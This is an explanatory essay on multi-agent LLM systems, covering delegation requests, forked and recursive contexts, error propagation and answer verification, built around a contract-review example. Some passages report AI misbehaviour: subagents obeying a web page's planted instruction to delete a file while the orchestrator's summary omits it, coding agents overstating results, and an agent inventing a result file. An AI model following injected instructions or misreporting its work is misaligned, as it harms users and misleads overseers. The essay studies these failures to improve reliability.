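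The context an orchestrator selects can also be false. One GAIA question was how many of twelve Chinese zodiac figures in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art had a visible hand. In its first request, the orchestrator suggested an incorrect range of catalogue numbers from its general knowledge. The subagent looked them up and reported that they belonged to unrelated works, so the second request told the next subagent not to use them. That request still described the figures as probably from the Tang dynasty. Only the third request identified them as Qing dynasty jade. The system reached the right answer, 11, after ten attempts.

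The subagent could catch the wrong numbers because it could check them against the museum's records. If a request misstates what the user wants, the subagent usually has nothing to check it against. For example, if the user objects to exit fees but the request says they are acceptable, the subagent won't find the objection in the contract.

### Sending the whole history

A forked context, as in Anthropic's advisor tool, needs no written request. The executor, the cheaper model that does the task, calls the adviser with an empty tool call, and any input it added would not reach the adviser. Anthropic's server sends the adviser the full transcript, including the system prompt, the tool definitions, all earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn. The adviser has no tools and can only reply with guidance, such as a plan or a correction.

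The adviser may still overlook a remark by the user in a long transcript. If the transcript exceeds the adviser's length limit, the executor receives an error and continues without advice.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports gains for two models when Claude Opus 4.6 advised them. With the adviser, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repairs in nine programming languages, and cost 11.9 per cent less per task. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 41.2 per cent on BrowseComp with the adviser and 19.7 per cent alone. Haiku with the adviser scored 29 per cent lower than Sonnet alone, in relative terms, but cost 85 per cent less per task.

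The Haiku result is large and rests on 1,266 problems, each attempted once. The Sonnet result is harder to interpret because Sonnet alone ran with thinking on, while Sonnet with an adviser ran with thinking off and a special coding prompt. The gain and the saving therefore can't be attributed to the adviser alone. Anthropic also compared having an adviser with having none, so its figures don't show whether a fork works better than a well-written request to the same strong model. Anthropic says the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the adviser's.

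The adviser typically writes 400 to 700 tokens of advice, or 1,400 to 1,800 including its thinking, but it processes the whole transcript on each call. Three consultations on a 100,000-token transcript use about 300,000 input tokens, billed at the stronger model's price. The server can store the part that hasn't changed since the last call, which is then billed at a lower rate, but Anthropic says this saves money only from about the third call in a conversation.

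### Knowing when to ask

With a fork, the primary agent no longer chooses what to include, but it still has to decide when to call. That decision was the main weakness of Cognition's "smart friend" setup, in which SWE-1.5 could call Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help. In most subagent setups the stronger model delegates to weaker ones, but here the weaker model decided when to call the stronger one, and a model that fails to detect that a task is difficult has no reason to call for help. Yan writes that Sonnet closed only a small part of the performance gap because SWE-1.5 limited the quality of the whole system. Its successor, SWE-1.6, does better, though not yet as well as Cognition would like.

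A narrow question can also limit the advice. If the weaker model's request covers only one line of code, the stronger model might answer correctly and never mention that the whole approach is wrong. Besides sharing the full context, Cognition got better results by encouraging broad questions such as "what should I do?" and letting the stronger model comment on things outside the request.

Yan proposes taking part of the decision to call away from the weaker model. A developer can require at least one consultation per task, or one whenever a certain kind of problem comes up, such as conflicting edits to the same code. In Anthropic's tests, a reminder to consult the adviser, inserted before the second turn, raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 percentage points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet's, and slightly lowered Opus's. On tasks where the executor would normally have made its first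 call at turn 7 or later, the early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, probably because a fork contains only what the executor has read so far, which may be very little by the second turn. Anthropic recommends a first call after a few exploratory steps and, for difficult tasks, another near the end, when the test results are in the transcript.

### What a fork copies along with the facts

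Forking passes on the primary agent's false beliefs as well. Suppose that, while working on contract 9, the primary agent concluded that the company's standard terms override any minimum term in a supplier's contract, and that this is wrong. A fresh subagent that receives only a request for contract 17 knows nothing of this conclusion. If it finds a minimum term of three years, it will probably report it. A model with a forked context finds the same clause after reading, in the primary agent's confident prose, that such clauses don't matter. (If nobody corrects the conclusion, it is also a case of context poisoning.)

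A model given a fork of the history can still catch the mistake if the history contains evidence against it, such as the text of the standard terms. An adviser without tools can't look beyond that history, so it can't read files that the primary agent never opened. Yan found that when a question depended on such a file, the stronger model often made up a theory about its contents. The better reply was to tell the primary agent to read the file and ask again.

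Neither company reports how often a forked model repeats a false statement from the history. Such repetition should matter most when the second model is called to find the primary agent's mistakes, which is partly why Cognition gives its code reviewers a fresh context. A fork makes more sense when the second model is advising on the next step and the task depends on many small things the user has said.

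A middle course is to start a fresh context and have the software copy in the user's messages word for word, without the primary agent's conclusions. The second model then receives the remark about exit fees but not the mistaken rule about standard terms. It would also lack the useful findings from earlier steps, so the primary agent would have to add those.

### A poor and a good request for contract 17

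The original request, "Read contract 17 and report whether the company can end it within 30 days," is a poor one. It gives an incomplete objective and none of the other three parts. A better version might consist of the following lines.

| Line in the request | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| "The user wants to know which supplier contracts the company can end within 30 days. Assess contract 17." | The subagent treats the task as a general summary of the contract and gives the termination terms a single vague sentence. |
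| "The user's words were: 'Contracts with an exit fee don't count.' Report any payment that ending the contract would trigger, whatever the contract calls it." | This is the hand-off loss that produced the false "yes". The second sentence covers fees under other names, such as "break costs". |
| "Assume that the company gives notice on 12 October 2026. On what date would the contract end?" | The subagent reports "30 days' notice" when notice takes effect only at the end of a quarter. |
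| "The contract is in /contracts/17/. Read the main agreement and every schedule and annex in that folder." | The subagent opens the wrong file, or stops at clause 14.2 and misses the schedule with the three-year minimum term. |
| "The company's index lists this as a rolling contract. Nobody has checked that." | The subagent takes an unverified statement as established, as could have happened with the museum's catalogue numbers. |
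| "Do not assess other contracts, edit files or contact the supplier." | Two subagents do the same work, or one takes an action that nobody wanted. |
| "Answer yes, no or unclear. Quote the clauses you relied on, with their numbers, and list any file you could not open." | The primary agent receives a bare "yes" that it can't check, or mistakes an unread file for the absence of a fee. |
| "If the contract contradicts anything in this request, or the answer depends on something missing from it, report that and do not guess." | The subagent silently chooses one reading of an unclear instruction, or works around a false premise. |

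Withholding any tool that could contact the supplier enforces that ban better than a line in the request does. The other lines can't be replaced this way, but they are short. The whole request is about 300 tokens, or 12,000 for all 40 contracts. If each contract has 20,000 tokens, the request adds 1.5 per cent to the reading.

Since the primary agent will reuse the wording 40 times, it should first try the request on two or three contracts that someone has already read, including one with an exit fee. A wrong answer there can expose an omission before it affects the whole list. The last line of the request helps only when the subagent can tell that something is unclear. If the line about exit fees were missing, a subagent could follow all the others and still answer "yes". If the user had never mentioned exit fees, the primary agent would have had to ask about them before it could write that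 line.

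## Keeping the second model's work apart from the primary agent's context

Even with a good request for contract 17, the subagent will probably read some irrelevant pages and draw some wrong conclusions before correcting them. It may use 8,000 tokens reading a schedule of delivery addresses. It may conclude that a 2019 amendment sets the notice period, then find a later amendment and drop the idea. Only the subagent's answer enters the primary agent's history. If the primary agent did the work itself, all of it would stay in that history while it moved on to contract 18.

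Keeping the second model's work out of the primary agent's context saves tokens. It also helps because models use long contexts less accurately and because a discarded idea can keep influencing an agent that still has it in context.

### How accuracy falls as a context grows

A text can fit within a model's limit and still be too long for the model to use well. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5, which accepts up to 272,000 tokens, three tasks on inputs of increasing length, starting at about 8,000 tokens. The easiest task was to find one phrase hidden in unrelated text. In OOLONG, the model had to sort nearly every line into a category and answer a question about the totals. In OOLONG-Pairs, it had to list every pair of users whose lines met some condition.

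Accuracy fell faster when the answer depended on more of the input. Leading models can now find a single hidden phrase in more than a million tokens, but GPT-5 scored only 44 per cent on OOLONG with 131,000 tokens. On OOLONG-Pairs it scored 0.1 out of 100 with 32,000 tokens. This last score reflects both poor reading and the length of the answers. In one task, a model's code found 131 matching users, which makes 8,515 pairs to write out.

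By this measure, a single agent with all 40 contracts in its context could probably find the one that mentions a certain supplier. Counting the contracts with an exit fee would be harder, and finding every pair of contracts with conflicting terms would be harder still.

An agent's own history can cause trouble too. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts over a million tokens, but when it played Pokémon, it tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), calls this observation anecdotal. Both findings concern models from 2025, and newer ones may handle longer inputs.

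### A false goal in Pokémon

One false statement can poison even a short context. An early example comes from the same Pokémon project, which a software engineer with no connection to Google built and describes in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). The software sent Gemini 2.5 Pro a screenshot of Pokémon Blue and some data about the game's state, and Gemini chose the next button to press. About every 100 actions, the software replaced the recent messages with a summary.

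Gemini also kept a list of goals. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a blog post that quotes Google's account, reports that Gemini sometimes added made-up items to the list and then became "fixated on achieving impossible or irrelevant goals". The Google team called this context poisoning. Poisoning could also lead to a "black-out" strategy, in which Gemini deliberately let all its Pokémon faint instead of trying to walk out. The game then moved the player to the nearest Pokémon Center and took half the player's money.

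A false statement is particularly harmful in an agent's list of goals. A mistake in an old message may disappear at the next summary, but a goal is meant to stay until the agent achieves it, which never happens if the goal is impossible. The agent may also mistake its failure for a lack of effort.

The developer used separate instances of Gemini for some jobs. One planned routes through mazes, another worked out the order of pushes in boulder puzzles, and a third criticised the play every 25 turns, based on the last 100 actions. A pathfinder with its own context can explore dead ends without filling the main agent's history with them. But if the main agent chooses a destination because of a false goal, the pathfinder can only plan how to get there. The critic was more likely to notice a false goal. However, it could also introduce one, because it suggested what to do next from its general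 knowledge of the game, and the developer warns that these suggestions were often wrong or incomplete.

The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* says Gemini finished the game with significant technical support. During that first run, the developer kept changing the software and occasionally intervened. For the second run, which began in May 2025, the developer wiped Gemini's memory and promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system left Gemini stuck. Wiping the memory removes old false goals but doesn't prevent new ones. In June 2025, the developer still listed better memory management as a possible improvement.

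### Recursive language models

Zhang and colleagues' recursive language models isolate context more than an ordinary subagent does, because even the user's input can stay outside the top-level model's context. This top-level model, called the root, serves as the primary agent.

1. The software stores the input as a variable in a Python environment, which keeps its variables from one piece of code to the next.
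2. It gives the root the question, the length of the input and instructions for using the environment.
3. The root writes code that can search the input, cut it into pieces and send any piece to another model with a question.
4. The software runs the code and shows the root a shortened version of whatever the code printed. Answers from other models can stay in variables without the root ever reading them.
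5. The root writes more code, or ends the run by giving an answer or naming the variable that holds it.

The shortened output keeps the root's context small. If each turn adds at most c tokens and the context holds K, the root has at most K/c turns, or 136 when K = 272,000 and c = 2,000. But a single turn can contain a loop that makes thousands of secondary calls, whereas an ordinary primary agent has to write out each request.

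One run involved 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. The question described a vegetable stew made with fish and a town that holds a festival named after it, and the task was to find who won the beauty pageant in the festival's thirteenth year. GPT-5, the root model, began by searching for nine keywords. Some came from the question, but others, such as "dinengdeng" and "La Union", came from its general knowledge of Filipino food and places. The code printed up to five short passages for each keyword.

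One passage looked promising, so the root sent the document it came from to a second model, which named Maria Dalmacio as the likely winner. The root then made two more calls, one that reread the document and confirmed the year, the anniversary and the winner's full name, and one that removed her middle name. The answer was correct, and the run cost 7.9 cents.

The second model saw only the text that the root had chosen, so the confirming call could have caught a misreading of the document but couldn't have shown that a different document was the right one. If the root had guessed the wrong dish at the start, the secondary calls might have accurately extracted the winner of a different pageant.

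### What the calls add

The experiments compared recursive language models with the same models used directly and with other agents. In the table, "code, no calls" means the root could write code to examine the input but could not call another model. At depth 1 it could make single-answer calls, and at depth 3 the models it called could run their own environments and make further calls. GPT-5 made its secondary calls to the cheaper GPT-5-mini. The figures are scores out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets.

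| Set-up | Questions about code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 (no cost given) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| GPT-5, code, no calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
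| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |
| Qwen3-Coder, code, no calls | 66.0 ($0.18) | 46.0 ($0.82) | 43.5 ($0.32) | 17.3 ($1.77) |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 ($0.92) | 44.7 ($0.84) | 48.0 ($0.61) | 23.1 ($1.02) |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 ($1.65) | 68.7 ($1.10) | 32.0 ($0.80) | 21.1 ($1.67) |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.1, input in a file | 62.0 ($1.25) | 84.0 ($2.03) | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) |

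Much of the gain comes from keeping the input out of the context, which doesn't require a second model. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 alone couldn't fit the documents into its context. Letting it use code without calling a second model raised its score to 88.0, and adding those calls raised it by only 3.3 points, or five questions out of 150. OpenCode, another coding agent, scored 94.0 using GPT-5 with the input in a file, which was higher than every recursive version.

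Secondary calls made a bigger difference on OOLONG, where a keyword search can't reliably tell whether the answer to a question is, for example, a place or an abbreviation. GPT-5 did worse with code alone than with no code, while calls at depth 1 added 20 points. The test had only 50 tasks, so 20 points is about ten tasks, but the result makes sense. Contract review also requires judging meaning, since an exit fee may appear under another name.

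Zhang and colleagues report a median improvement of 13 per cent over Claude Code, but the comparison also involves different models, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the recursive design.

### How recursive runs fail

Qwen3-Coder often did worse with more depth. On the questions about code, its score fell from 66.0 without calls to 44.0 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to syntax errors, because every model that writes code for its own part of the task can make them. Qwen3-Coder made many more of these errors than GPT-5.

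In one OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder, as the root model, used secondary calls to sort the lines and then built the complete list of pairs in a variable. It could have returned the list then, but it began checking it and repeated the whole process five times. When the software prompted it for an answer, it wrote a new one instead of returning the list, and that answer was wrong.

Other runs ended too early because the root submitted its plan as the final answer. Costs also varied a lot. The median recursive run was cheaper than the median run of the model alone, but a few long runs raised the average. On one OOLONG task, Qwen3-Coder wrote a function that called a model once for each line of a 3,182-line input, whereas GPT-5 typically made about ten calls per task.

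A root can also divide a problem badly. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent alone and 50.6 per cent as a recursive model, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0 to 5.6. When the researchers added detailed instructions for splitting the problems up, the overall score rose to 65.6 and the mathematics score to 32.0. Similar instructions lowered GPT-5.2's overall score when it worked alone.

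### What models trained to call themselves show

Those experiments mostly relied on prompting existing models. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) instead trained models to call themselves and proved what such calls make possible in principle. They distinguish local space, the length of the longest single context, from global space, the combined length of all the contexts currently open.

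If no context can be longer than some multiple of S tokens, where S is at least the length of the input, a model that writes everything in one context can carry out computations of at most roughly S² steps. A recursive model with unlimited depth can carry out computations whose length is exponential in S.

In one proof, the model works out what memory cell p of a computer contains at step t from what a few cells contained at step t − 1. It asks about each of those cells in a fresh context, where it can ask about step t − 2 in the same way, and so on. Apart from the input, each context needs little more than the numbers p and t, which have few digits even when they are very large.

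This is less encouraging for ordinary subagents than it sounds. The proof assumes that the model never makes a mistake, the depth can become enormous, and the same questions may come up repeatedly. For any fixed depth, recursion is in theory no more powerful than one context that the software summarises from time to time. Claude Code's subagents go at most three layers below the main conversation by default, so the case for them depends on accuracy and cost in practice.

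The paper's best experimental evidence comes from Go on a 4 × 4 board. Yang, Srebro and Li trained three small models of the same size to reproduce the search an exact program used to prove who would win. The first model wrote the whole search in a single context. It reproduced 73.4 per cent of searches on positions like those in training, and 1.0 per cent of searches longer than any in training. The second could erase parts of its context and keep summaries, and its figures were 71.0 and 5.6 per cent. The third used recursive calls, and its figures were 91.8 and 38.5 per cent.

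A follow-up paper, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), offers an explanation. The researchers trained two kinds of small model on the same worked calculations to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One kind saw the entire calculation at each step, while the other, the recursive model, saw only the current subproblem. Both were almost always right on calculations no longer than the longest in training. On those 1.5 to 2 times as long, the recursive model was right 99.6 per cent of the time and the other 14.2 per cent, not much better than guessing a digit.

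The model with the full view can learn shortcuts, such as copying a number that happens to match the answer in the training examples. The recursive model can't see that number. If x is the full text and Π(x) is the part a model can see, its output has the form

g(Π(x)),

so changes elsewhere in x can't affect it. Yang and colleagues call this invariance, and their guarantee covers only subproblems that the model has already learned to solve. The recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4 per cent on calculations more than five times the training limit, where some individual subproblems were also longer than before.

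Invariance helps when the hidden text is irrelevant and hurts when it contains something like the user's remark about exit fees.

### Separate messages, shared state

Context isolation controls which messages a model sees. It does not necessarily separate their state, meaning the files, databases, saved notes and stored results that remain between calls. Suppose the subagent for contract 9 writes in a shared notes file that the company's standard terms override any minimum term. If the subagent for contract 17 reads that file, it receives the same false rule as it would have from a forked context, although neither model saw the other's messages. (A later section describes supposedly isolated agents that shared a message board.)

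This can happen by design. The instructions for LongCoT-mini tell the root to store each answer in a Python dictionary and copy it into any later request that needs it. The request labels these answers as verified and includes the instruction "use EXACTLY, do not recompute". The root is supposed to check every answer before storing it, but if a wrong one gets through, all the calls that depend on it will be told to use the same wrong answer without rechecking it.

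A cache of finished answers can have a similar effect, because it can return an old mistake to a call that would otherwise have started fresh. A cache of the model's internal calculations for a text is less risky, since it only saves the work of processing that text again and shouldn't add new claims. Developers can reduce these risks by giving each subagent its own copy of the files and letting only the primary agent write to shared notes.

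Even with separate state, parallel calls can't correct one another. If the subagent for contract 3 finds a master agreement that changes the notice period for every supplier, the other 39 will finish without that information, and the primary agent will receive it only if the answer for contract 3 includes it. Splitting one document can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. One example in Zhang and colleagues' prompt cuts a text into ten pieces by character count, which could put a definition in one piece and the clause that uses it in another.

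Sequential calls can pass information from one to the next. Another example in that prompt processes a book one section at a time and gives the last call the notes from earlier sections. Those notes could supply the missing definition but also carry an early misreading into the final answer.

### How an error at depth two reaches the root

Suppose the subagent for contract 17, at depth one, calls another model, at depth two, to read a 12-page schedule. Page 12 sets a minimum term of three years, but the scan is poor and the depth-two model can't read it. It returns: "No minimum term on pages 1 to 11. Page 12 unreadable." The subagent then reports to the primary agent: "Yes. Clause 14.2 allows termination on 30 days' notice, and the schedule sets no minimum term."

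The subagent did open the file, so it may not have listed the file as one it couldn't open. If the primary agent checks clause 14.2, it will find the clause exactly as quoted. The only sign of trouble was the remark about page 12, which remains in a context the primary agent never sees. The data processing inequality applies here too. Unless the subagent looks at the schedule itself, its answer can't contain more information about page 12 than the reply it received, and may contain much less.

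Some systems remove even more. In the basic design behind the Go experiment, Yang and colleagues add only the answer to the caller's context and delete both the question and the working, so a caller might see "No" without the question it answered. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, they kept each question with its answer and showed every call the original problem. The LongCoT-mini instructions, by contrast, tell each call to return only a final value.

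Code can also spread an error widely before the root sees the result. In the OOLONG-Pairs run with 131 matching users, each user appears in 130 pairs. If a secondary call mislabelled one question and this added a user who didn't belong, 130 of the 8,515 pairs would be false. These pairs would contain ordinary user numbers in the correct format, and nothing in the list would connect them to the mislabelled question. The software could log every secondary call for a person to read later, but a root that sees only the final list would have no particular reason to check the log.

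## Handling the returned answer, and how a wrong one spreads

In the example of the unreadable schedule, the subagent received a warning about page 12 and left it out of its answer. The subagent was working as the developer intended when it condensed its findings, but the warning it dropped happened to matter. It could just as easily have dropped its sources, its uncertainty or a failed search. Isolation keeps all of this out of the primary agent's history, which usually helps while the work is going on. It becomes a problem when the answer arrives, because the primary agent has to decide whether to rely on the answer without seeing how the subagent reached it.

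### What the answer leaves out

Suppose one subagent finds a clear notice clause in contract 16 and is almost certain that the company can leave. Another finds two conflicting amendments in contract 17 and leans only slightly towards "yes". Both return "Yes, on 30 days' notice." If the recipient then relies on both answers equally, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence laundering" in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. In their numerical example, a model chooses among three search queries, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in the other. It sends the first query in both cases, so the recipient can't tell a firm choice from a near tie. A tidy format can make this worse, because a completed field looks as if someone has checked it.

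The paper is mostly an argument, but it includes a small experiment. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered each multi-hop question 20 times by searching the web. The experiment measured how much the answers varied, then tested what a recipient would need to predict which questions had produced unstable answers. Data from the model's internal state worked best, and a confidence score or a written note recovered only part of the signal. Developers who use commercial models usually can't access the internal state, so a written note is the realistic option.

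A subagent may also claim more than its actions established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) identifies the main problem as agents taking a real action but reporting a broader outcome than it supports. In one case, an agent filtered the output of a linter, a program that checks code for faults, down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms." That line is evidence that the linter ran, but not that it found no faults. Similarly, a subagent that has read clause 14.2 has established that a notice clause exists, but not that the company can leave.

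Even an accurate answer can omit something serious. In a case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user wanted advice from a web page that contained a planted instruction to delete a file. One subagent fetched the page and another verified its contents, and both also followed the instruction. The orchestrator accepted their responses and gave the user a confident summary of the page without mentioning the deleted file.

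A person watching the run may know more than the primary agent. In one of Vercel's examples, the user interface shows every step of the subagent's work, while the primary agent receives only the last piece of text. The user could notice the remark about page 12, but only by reading the subagent's steps.

### Forms of returned answer

The developer can recover some of the lost information by choosing what the second model must return. The main options are below, and one answer can combine several of them.

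| Form | Example for contract 17 | What the primary agent can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Free summary | "The company can leave on 30 days' notice under clause 14.2." | A conflict with something already in its context, or a doubt that the second model happened to mention |
| Fixed fields | Can end: yes. End date: 11 November 2026. Exit fee: none. | A missing or impossible value, such as an end date before the notice date |
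| Quotations with locations | The words of clause 14.2, with the file and page | Invented or altered wording, or a quotation that doesn't support the conclusion |
| Explicit "not found" | "No exit fee found in the main agreement or on pages 1 to 11 of the schedule. Page 12 not read." | A gap in the search |
| Separate failure signal | Status: incomplete. Reason: page 12 unreadable. | Unfinished work, even if the accompanying text sounds confident |

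A free-form summary suits open questions, but the agent reading it can't tell what was left out. LangChain suggests that developers can use code to return selected data from the subagent's run alongside its final message. For the contract review, the software could attach a list of the files the subagent opened, taken from its tool call records. The subagent can't leave a file off that list, although it may still have misread a file it opened.

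If the answer comes back in fixed fields, ordinary software can check it before the primary agent sees it. However, if a field accepts only "yes" or "no", a model that has found no clear answer has to guess. Such a field also can't record that a fee applies only in the first two years. The developer should therefore allow "unclear" and leave space for a reason.

Software can check that a quotation is accurate by searching the file for the quoted words, but deciding whether those words support the conclusion takes judgement. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system for judging whether an agent met certain criteria. To check whether a claim is supported, the system gives a separate model call that one claim and the material it cites. It rejects the claim if the claim goes beyond that material, or if the checking model's reply doesn't follow the required format, so that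 a malfunction can't count as approval. This check would accept "clause 14.2 allows termination on 30 days' notice" and should reject "the company can leave without paying". It would miss a minimum term on page 12 if the claim didn't cite it.

A bare "no exit fee" is as ambiguous as WebFetch's reports of absence, so an explicit "not found" is useful only if the subagent also describes what it searched.

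A failure signal needs similar care. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system whose worker agent returns a status of "done", "blocked", "more work", "infeasible" or "error". A separate mechanism checks "done" by compiling the translated code, reviewing it and running tests. A contract has no equivalent of a compiler, so "done" remains the subagent's own report.

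*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* recommends that a claim of success include the version of the work it covers, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it, and anything still unverified. For contract 17, the subagent would name the signed agreement and its amendments, state that it assumed notice on 12 October 2026, cite clause 14.2, and add that it could not read page 12. The note about page 12 is the easiest of these to leave out, and it would have prevented the mistake.

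### The chance that an error gets through

How much a better form helps depends on what the primary agent does with the answer. Let p be the chance that a returned answer is wrong, d the chance that the primary agent notices a wrong answer, and r the chance that it then repairs the error. The agent can also do harm, so let f be the chance that it rejects a right answer and h the chance that it then replaces it with a wrong one. The chance of ending up with a wrong entry after one call is

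p(1 − d) + pd(1 − r) + (1 − p)fh.

The first term covers wrong answers the agent doesn't notice, the second covers wrong answers it notices but fails to repair, and the third covers right answers it makes wrong. The first two terms add up to p(1 − dr), so the rates of noticing and repairing affect this sum only through their product. An agent that notices 90 per cent of wrong answers but repairs only half of those removes 45 per cent of the errors.

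With p = 0.10 and 40 contracts, the results are as follows.

| The primary agent's handling | Error per contract | Expected wrong entries | Chance that the whole list is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything (d = 0, f = 0) | 0.100 | 4.0 | 1.5% |
| d = 0.4, r = 0.5, f = 0 | 0.080 | 3.2 | 4% |
| d = 0.9, r = 0.9, f = 0 | 0.019 | 0.8 | 46% |
| d = 0.9, r = 0.9, f = 0.05, h = 0.2 | 0.028 | 1.1 | 32% |

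In the last row, the agent rejects only one right answer in 20 and spoils only a fifth of those. This still adds almost half as many errors again, because right answers are nine times as common as wrong ones. The better the second model is, the more this matters. If p is 0.01 and the other values stay the same, the error per contract is about 0.012, so the agent's intervention makes the list slightly worse. Intervening reduces errors only if

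pdr > (1 − p)fh,

which for these values means that the second model must be wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

The formula counts an error that the agent notices but can't repair as a wrong entry. The agent could instead mark that contract "unclear" and leave it to a person, which is much better than a false "yes" when the list leads to termination letters. In the second row of the table, this would apply to 0.8 contracts on average, leaving 2.4 unflagged wrong entries.

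The last column also assumes that errors on different contracts are independent, which makes the chance of a perfect list (1 − e) to the power of 40, where e is the error rate per contract. The assumption fails when errors share a cause, such as the missing remark about exit fees. In an extreme case, a single fault might make every entry wrong 8 per cent of the time, with no other errors. Then e would still be 0.08 and the average number of wrong entries would still be 3.2, but the list would be fully right 92 per cent of the time. Shared causes therefore tend to make both perfect lists and very bad lists more common than they would be if errors were independent.

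Detection can also have a shared cause. A primary agent that accepts one answer without a quotation will probably accept them all. But if it notices a mention of an exit fee in one answer, it can correct the request and run all 40 calls again. The values of d and r also depend on the form of the answer, so a developer should estimate them for the form in use.

### How often agents notice a wrong result

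The closest evidence about d comes from experiments with ordinary tools. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) put faults into 24 multi-step tasks such as booking travel and managing files. Some faults produced an error message. Others made the tool return a value of the right type but with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with an item missing. The experiments tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking.

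The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with an error message and 58.8 per cent of trials with a plausible wrong value. But they also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of trials without a fault, partly because the simulated environments sometimes produced errors of their own. If agents in the corrupted trials would have made such reports at the same rate regardless of the corruption, the wrong value itself caused a report in about 44 per cent of the remaining trials:

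(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44.

This is a rough estimate, but it is close to the value of 0.4 in the table's second row. The 26.8 per cent figure does not estimate f, because reporting a problem is different from rejecting a right answer. Reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than similar non-reasoning models, although they changed their plans more often.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found a bigger difference between visible and hidden faults. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks with simulated tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 per cent of tasks when nothing went wrong, 49 per cent when a tool gave a temporary error message, and 5.75 per cent when a tool's first result was plausible but wrong. Repeating the call would have produced the right result in that last case, but the agent apparently had little reason to repeat it.

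The two studies differ on whether a warning helps. Kraishan added a prompt line telling one pair of models to check each tool result, which made no measurable difference. In ToolMaze, a prompt that warned about failures raised Sonnet's success on temporary hidden faults from 5.75 to 27.75 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 6.75 to 43.25. MiniMax-M2.7 did not improve. On tasks without faults, the warning lowered Sonnet's score by 0.75 points and Gemini's by 2.5. These small drops could be chance, but they are consistent with warned agents sometimes rejecting good results.

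*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment that illustrates this trade-off more clearly. Expressing doubt only about wrong answers cut people's acceptance of them from 59 to 34 per cent and had no significant effect on their acceptance of right answers. With a more realistic method, only 69 per cent of the flagged answers were wrong, and acceptance of the right answers it flagged fell from 87 to 49 per cent. If primary agents react in a similar way, asking a second model to express doubt will raise f as well as d, unless the doubts tend to fall on wrong answers.

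### Recovering from a failure that the agent can see

Once the primary agent notices a failure, its response should depend on the cause. A subagent that stopped because a server was busy may succeed on a second attempt. If the subagent had the wrong file path, the primary agent needs to correct the path in its request. If the file is password-protected, the primary agent should tell the user.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested how the delivery of an error message affects whether a model repeats a failed call, corrects it or stops. The tests used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of failure, each calling for a different one of these responses. The software either left the error in the tool result or restated it in a note presented as a user message. It could also add a sentence of guidance, such as that retrying should work,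 and keep or remove the failed call.

When the error was in the tool result and there was no guidance, five of the first six models retried a call after a temporary failure in at most 37 per cent of cases. Restating the error in a note and adding a sentence of guidance each improved the next action in five of the six. But without guidance, the note made two models less likely to stop when no retry could succeed. The experiments with guidance test whether a model follows a correct instruction, not whether it can diagnose the failure itself.

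Removing the failed call from the history caused a serious problem for Llama models. After a failure that no retry could fix, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95 per cent of cases when given the original error message, but in only 2 per cent when the software removed the failed call and added the note to the earlier request. The model stopped every time when the software kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it. For most other models, the last two arrangements performed about equally well.

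Woo and colleagues built the new-message version into software that had to recognise failures by itself. On ToolMaze's visible errors, the software raised the pass rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It gave correct guidance for only 29.8 per cent of these errors. An alternative that was given the exact kind of each fault raised the pass rate by a further 16.8 and 18.5 points, respectively. On Kraishan's tasks, the software made no measurable difference.

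They also tested a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the note, the agent wrote a result file with made-up contents in two of six runs with one model and three of six with the other. With the note, it reported the access problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. These numbers are small, but the test is relevant because a primary agent must not invent a result when a subagent fails.

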